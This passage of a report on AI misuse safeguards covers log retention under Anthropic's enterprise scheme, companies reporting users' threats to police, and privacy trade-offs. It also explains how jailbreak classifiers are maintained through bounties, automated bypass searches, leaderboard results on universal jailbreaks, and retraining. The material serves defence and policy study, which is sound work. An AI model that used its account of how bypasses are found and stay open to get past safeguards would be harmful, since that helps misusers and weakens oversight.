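| Can software compare requests over time? | No | Yes | Yes |

This arrangement is close to ideal for a bank worried about a stolen key or a rogue employee, because the bank wants to catch the culprit and is allowed to read its own files. It works less well when the customer itself is misusing Claude, because that customer would receive the warning about its own behaviour and could decline to investigate. Anthropic could presumably still cut the customer off based on the alert, but without seeing the evidence.

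Comparing activity across customers is also harder. Anthropic originally justified retention by saying it has to correlate data over time and between accounts. If an attacker uses API keys stolen from five companies, the conversations are now stored separately under five sets of encryption keys, and Anthropic can match only the outlines of the alerts. No one has published a test of how much this reduces detection.

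Nobody outside Anthropic knows how far back the software looks. Anthropic describes a "rolling window" of traffic without giving its length, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the length affects what an attacker could hide by working slowly. Anthropic also hasn't argued that 30 days is the necessary retention period. Until EFS was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. Either it thought these customers posed little risk, or stored data was less essential than it had suggested in June.

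EFS is free apart from the cloud provider's storage charges, but it suits organisations with a security team to review the alerts. More than 100 customers helped design it, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider systemically important. A psychotherapist with an ordinary paid subscription also has confidential notes but does not get EFS.

### When a company calls the police

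*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases in which Anthropic reported a user to the police without being asked. In one, a user in San Francisco told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. The company notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

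About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she told it that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, a review team read them because they were so serious, and Anthropic reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

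Brinsa doesn't think Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case, but he objects that its policies state what the company may do and not who decides, how quickly, by what standard, or what happens to conversations that don't meet it. The gap between Friday and Tuesday supports his objection. Nearly four days was a long time if the threat was credible, and if it wasn't, it's unclear why the police needed to know.

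In OpenAI's best-known case, the company banned an account for violent content in June 2025 and considered telling the police, but judged that the case didn't meet its threshold for doing so. In February 2026 the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in Canada. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, and the company told Canadian officials that it had made its criteria for referral more flexible.

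The table compares the companies' rules. Its entries on consumer chats, and on human review at OpenAI and Google, come from policies published in 2025. Companies often revise such policies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Kept until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with longer periods for flagged text | Kept until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties | Kept for 18 months by default in the Gemini app |
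| Business customers on the strongest models | 30 days, in the customer's own cloud under EFS | Nothing kept for eligible customers | Depends on the service and contract |
| Human reading | Approved reviewers, usually after a flag | A small trained team reads conversations that suggest a plan to harm others | Reviewers read a sample of chats, which Google separates from the account and may keep for three years |
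| Police | Reports some threats, with no published threshold | May refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | May give authorities information to prevent death or serious injury |

Google's sampling is the most intrusive in one way, because a person may read a chat that nothing had flagged. OpenAI's rule on referral is the most specific, but it still leaves much to judgement about what counts as "imminent". In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the account but did not consider it alarming enough to report.

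A company deciding when to call the police can make the same two errors as a filter, but the stakes are much higher. It can miss somebody who goes on to commit a massacre, or cause armed officers to turn up at the door of somebody who was joking, drunk or writing a story. The public hears about failures to report after people die, but most needless reports never reach a newspaper, so companies that respond to bad publicity will tend to report more and more. Publishing the number of referrals, with how many led to a charge and how many the police dropped, would put some pressure on them to report less.

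Child sexual abuse material is simpler, because US law requires online services to report what they find. Threats are left to the company's discretion.

### What privacy advocates object to

People ask fewer questions when they think somebody may read them. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013, visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell, according to a study by the legal scholar Jon Penney, even though there was nothing wrong with reading them. People ask chatbots far more personal questions than they would look up in an encyclopaedia, including questions about illnesses, marriages and immigration papers, so self-censorship could do more harm there.

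Companies answer that software does nearly all the checking and looks only for serious harm. This is a good answer for users who worry about curious employees, but a weaker one for users who worry about what the company can hand over to the state. Users also have to take it on trust, because they can't verify which conversations a person has opened. Anthropic offers eligible organisations an audit log of access to their data. It could technically also notify consumers after someone accesses their data, except where a notice would warn a suspect.

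In May 2025, during a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The order stood until late September, and the court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve. Not storing conversations protects users' privacy better than logging who accesses them or promising to limit their use.

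EFS doesn't restore that protection. The text still exists for 30 days, and a litigant can demand it from the customer instead of from Anthropic. A bank may prefer this because it can contest the demand itself, but its clients are no better off.

People who need confidentiality can also switch to open-weight models. A lawyer can run one on their own computer without leaving a record that anyone else can reach, but the model also has no filter. If monitoring drives careful, honest users to such models, companies lose some of the ordinary traffic they use to learn what normal use looks like. Criminals already use these models to avoid monitoring.

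Aggregate analysis offers a partial compromise between monitoring and privacy. Anthropic described such a system, called Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, another model describes each group, and analysts see only groups large enough to hide any one person. Analysts can discover a new kind of scam without reading anyone's chat. The method is weakest against the misuse that weapons filters most need to stop, because one person planning an attack doesn't form a group, and acting against an account requires linking the pattern back to a person.

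OpenAI is testing a stricter privacy protection for business customers, which it calls private inference. Metz reports that the company would be unable to see prompts or answers even while its computers were processing them. A filter could in principle run inside the same sealed system and still block a request, but nobody at OpenAI could read the conversation to check whether the filter had been right.

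## How are filters kept up to date?

A company can correct a filter's mistakes only if somebody finds them. It has to keep looking, because even a well-designed filter gets worse over time if it never changes.

### Why a fixed filter gets worse

Filters need updating because attackers keep learning how to get around them. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during a public demonstration in February 2025, and people got past them within a week.

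*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports how well old attacks still work. FAR.AI combined more than 60 techniques that were already public into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. Against Grok 4.5, the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided ones produced 385. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, they produced 18 and 231. None worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a company can defend against these techniques if it keeps up with them.

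New models can also make an old filter's rules too narrow. Anthropic's earlier biology filters targeted novices copying known weapons, but its September 2026 threat report describes experts using its models for original research that those rules didn't cover. Training the filters on more jailbreaks wouldn't have helped, because no one had used a jailbreak. Anthropic had to change the rules, and with Fable 5 it extended them to cover a wide range of dual-use biology. It also updated its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons that summer, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

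The rules may soon need revising again. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety said he expected a "Mythos moment" for biology, meaning a jump like the one that caused alarm about AI hacking in 2026.

A filter can become stricter than it needs to be as other developers release more capable models. Anthropic's July 2026 policy for Fable 5 blocks searches for software flaws that other widely available models can't find, and there are fewer such flaws as those models improve. A classifier trained in July would keep blocking searches for all the flaws in the July set, with no safety benefit for those that other models could by then find.

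An answer that is useless to an attacker today may become useful once an AI agent can feed it into specialised biology software, so filters may need new rules. Keeping filters up to date also means removing rules, and each removal requires a judgement about what attackers can get elsewhere. If companies base that judgement on whichever rival has the weakest safeguards, all of them will end up loosening their filters.

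### How long a bypass stays open

The number of working bypasses at any moment depends on how often attackers find them and how long each one lasts:

average number open = number found per week × average weeks each stays open

Suppose attackers find one serious bypass a week. The company takes four weeks to learn of each one and two more to repair it, so on average six are open. If the company halved its repair time, five would be open. If it learned of each bypass after one week instead of four, three would be open. In this example, speeding up discovery helps more than speeding up repair, which is one reason companies pay outsiders to attack their filters.

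The formula assumes that each repair closes one bypass. A repair that also closes similar bypasses does better than the formula assumes, and a bypass that nobody reports stays open until some other change happens to close it.

### Finding bypasses

Anthropic used to run bug bounties as one-off tests but now uses them regularly to maintain its filters. In May 2025 it invited people from its earlier programme and new applicants to attack the safeguards it was preparing for stronger models, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Between April 20 and September 11, 2026, it ran bounties against three generations of its live biological-weapons classifiers. If it replaced each generation in turn during that period, a version lasted about seven weeks on average.

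The prizes direct attackers towards the flaws that matter most. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that in the 2025 demonstration, the first person to pass all eight levels with separate jailbreaks could earn $10,000, and the first to pass them all with a single universal jailbreak could earn $20,000.

Bounties reach only people willing to sell their findings to the company. To learn what others have found, Anthropic hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, it said in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, anyone can also email the company about a jailbreak, and it updates its classifiers based on how people use its models.

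Investigators outside the companies sometimes see more than any single company can. In July 2026, University of Cambridge researchers reported that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for tasks that included designing explosive devices, according to The Irish Times. Each company could see only the requests sent to its own model.

Government testers can find a bypass before the public gets the model. Under the voluntary US framework, companies can give the government access up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI submitted Astra this way. But the framework is confidential, and neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders can't tell how many bypasses these reviews have caught.

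The newest way to find bypasses is automated. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined, because it expected to face more sophisticated attackers, including state-sponsored teams. It was moderately confident that it could do this by January 2027, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026.

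The company compared its automated system with the best human submission for each of eight bounty questions, across all three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

This is a strong result because the system had to beat the best of many participants on every question. The result doesn't show that the system found a universal jailbreak for each generation, since it could have won a comparison with a partial answer that beat everyone else's. Anthropic plans to publish details but hasn't said how much computing power the system used or whether it could learn from the bounty submissions.

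UK AISI has shown that attackers can automate the search too. But they have to work through accounts that Anthropic can ban, and Anthropic can run its own system before a classifier goes live.

### From a report to a repair

Staff first have to reproduce the bypass. They check that it works on the live system and that the answer gives an attacker real help, since some reports only exploit flaws in the grading. They also have to rule out software bugs, which retraining can't fix.

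The company then makes training data. As when it first builds a filter, it can have a language model write many variations of the reported attack, along with harmless requests that resemble it.

The company can then retrain the existing classifier or add another one beside it. Adding one is quicker and leaves the old classifier unchanged, but the false alarms add up. If each of ten classifiers wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and they rarely flag the same ones, together they wrongly flag about 0.5%, or one in 200. The extra classifier Anthropic added in June 2026 increased false alarms in this way. A company that keeps adding classifiers eventually has to merge them.

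Retraining a filter on new attacks can make it worse at catching old ones, so the company has to test each new version on every attack that earlier versions stopped. Even if the new version blocks all 300 old attacks in a test, the true share that gets through could still be as high as 1%, and a persistent attacker would soon succeed at that rate.

The company also has to check for new false alarms, which takes far more data. It would need about 47,000 harmless conversations for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the false positive rate had doubled from 0.05% to 0.1%. A company in a hurry may be tempted to skip this check, because a missed attack could do far more harm than annoying a few more programmers.

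Releasing an updated filter is the simplest step, since it runs on the company's own servers and users don't have to install anything. The release can still go wrong, as it did when UK AISI received a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5.

Companies say a lot about how long it takes to find a bypass but very little about how long the later steps take. The table gives the best available figures.

| Step | Time | Cost |
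|---|---|---|
| Finding bypasses through bounties | Weeks to months | $95,000 in rewards for Anthropic's first programme |
| Finding them with government experts | Six hours for UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | A little over £400 at the institute's top salary |
| Finding them automatically | 24 to 48 hours for Anthropic's system | Over 700,000 GPU-hours for OpenAI's search of GPT-5.6 |
| Reproducing, retraining, checking and releasing, for one technique | 20 days in June 2026, including a government review | No published figure |
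| Rewriting the rules for a whole subject | About eight weeks for the August 2026 biology update | No published figure |

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's search would have cost about $1.4 million.

Running the filters probably costs more than repairing them. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying in January that the weapons classifiers made up close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Observer also gives Anthropic's projected 2025 revenue as $4.5 billion and its gross margin as 40%, which puts the cost of serving customers at about $2.7 billion, and 5% of that is $135 million. The true figure for 2025 was lower because Anthropic introduced the classifiers mid-year and only on some models, but even a tenth of $135 million would be far more than the company has reported paying in bounties. The 2026 redesign cut the overhead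 to about 1% on one model, which also left more money for larger classifiers.

### Attacks the filter hasn't seen

Repairs would matter less if a filter could recognise attacks that weren't in its training data. How well it does so depends on how those attacks differ from the ones it trained on. Claude's self-assessment still caught most violations of a kind that Anthropic had left out of its training. Google's probes often failed on prompts much longer than those in their training data, and even the best probes missed far more attacks when another model wrote a new disguise for each one. A company that tests its filter only on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks will therefore overestimate how well it stops new ones.

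A few examples of a new attack can be enough to repair a filter. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues gave a classifier one example of each attack strategy, along with machine-written variations on it. Attacks of the same kind then succeeded less than a 240th as often as before, and attacks that differed more from the examples succeeded less than a 15th as often. For example, an attack that had worked 48% of the time would work less than 0.2% of the time if it was of the same kind, and less than 3.2% of the time if it differed more.

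Anthropic and OpenAI have each recently closed a known bypass in a live system almost completely, but UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that a filter will stop the next attack.

### Anthropic's hold on new models

If a company's filters can't keep up with its models, it can delay releasing the models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had recently "paused the general release of new frontier models". The pause pushed back some launches and would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". Anthropic had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

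The hold on releases has no end date. In a separate delay described in the same essay, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model back six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Johnson's article treats the two as one six-week delay, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports them separately.

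The hold doesn't affect models already on sale, including Fable 5.2, whose safeguards Anthropic had described three weeks earlier as at least as robust as its predecessor's. The hold is consistent with that description because a classifier that is good enough for Fable 5.2 may not be good enough for a more capable model, so a filter can become inadequate even if it hasn't changed.

Anthropic hasn't said what revealed the problem. In October it had judged the findings of its automated system more substantial than those of its bounty programme, so the system may have found weaknesses that the programme had missed.

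According to Amodei, the hold will end when the classifiers reach the standard that Anthropic believes more capable models need. The passage doesn't give a number, a test or an outside judge. The blog Tech Trenches complains that "Anthropic decides what satisfied means". It mainly criticizes the training delay, which it says outsiders can't audit because they never saw the original schedule. The complaint applies at least as well to the hold, because outsiders don't know which models Anthropic is holding back or when it would otherwise have released them. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's main products for the quarter had already come out, so the hold may have had little effect on its business so far.

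In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, sees "many huge problems" with giving the government the power to block releases but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products. Amodei largely agrees. He wants the government to be able to block a release that poses an unacceptable risk, and he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

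Outside checks are weak for now. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls employee-like access, but the passage about the hold gives them no say in ending it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls such evaluators a partial answer to who decides whether a company's risk assessments are good enough, and says they haven't received the full access the companies promised. OpenAI, which held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it worked to meet its own safety standards, has a board committee that can oversee such decisions, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The committee belongs to the company's affiliated foundation, so it is more independent than the staff who build the models but isn't an outside regulator.

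Anthropic could set a checkable condition for ending its hold without waiting for a law. It already has eight test questions, a way of scoring answers against an unguarded model, and a system that finds bypasses within two days. It could publish a pass mark, for example that a fixed number of hours of searching finds no bypass that answers more than five of the eight questions. It could also publish a limit on false positives, so that it couldn't pass simply by blocking more. CAISI or UK AISI could then run the test on the new classifiers and publish the result before the release.
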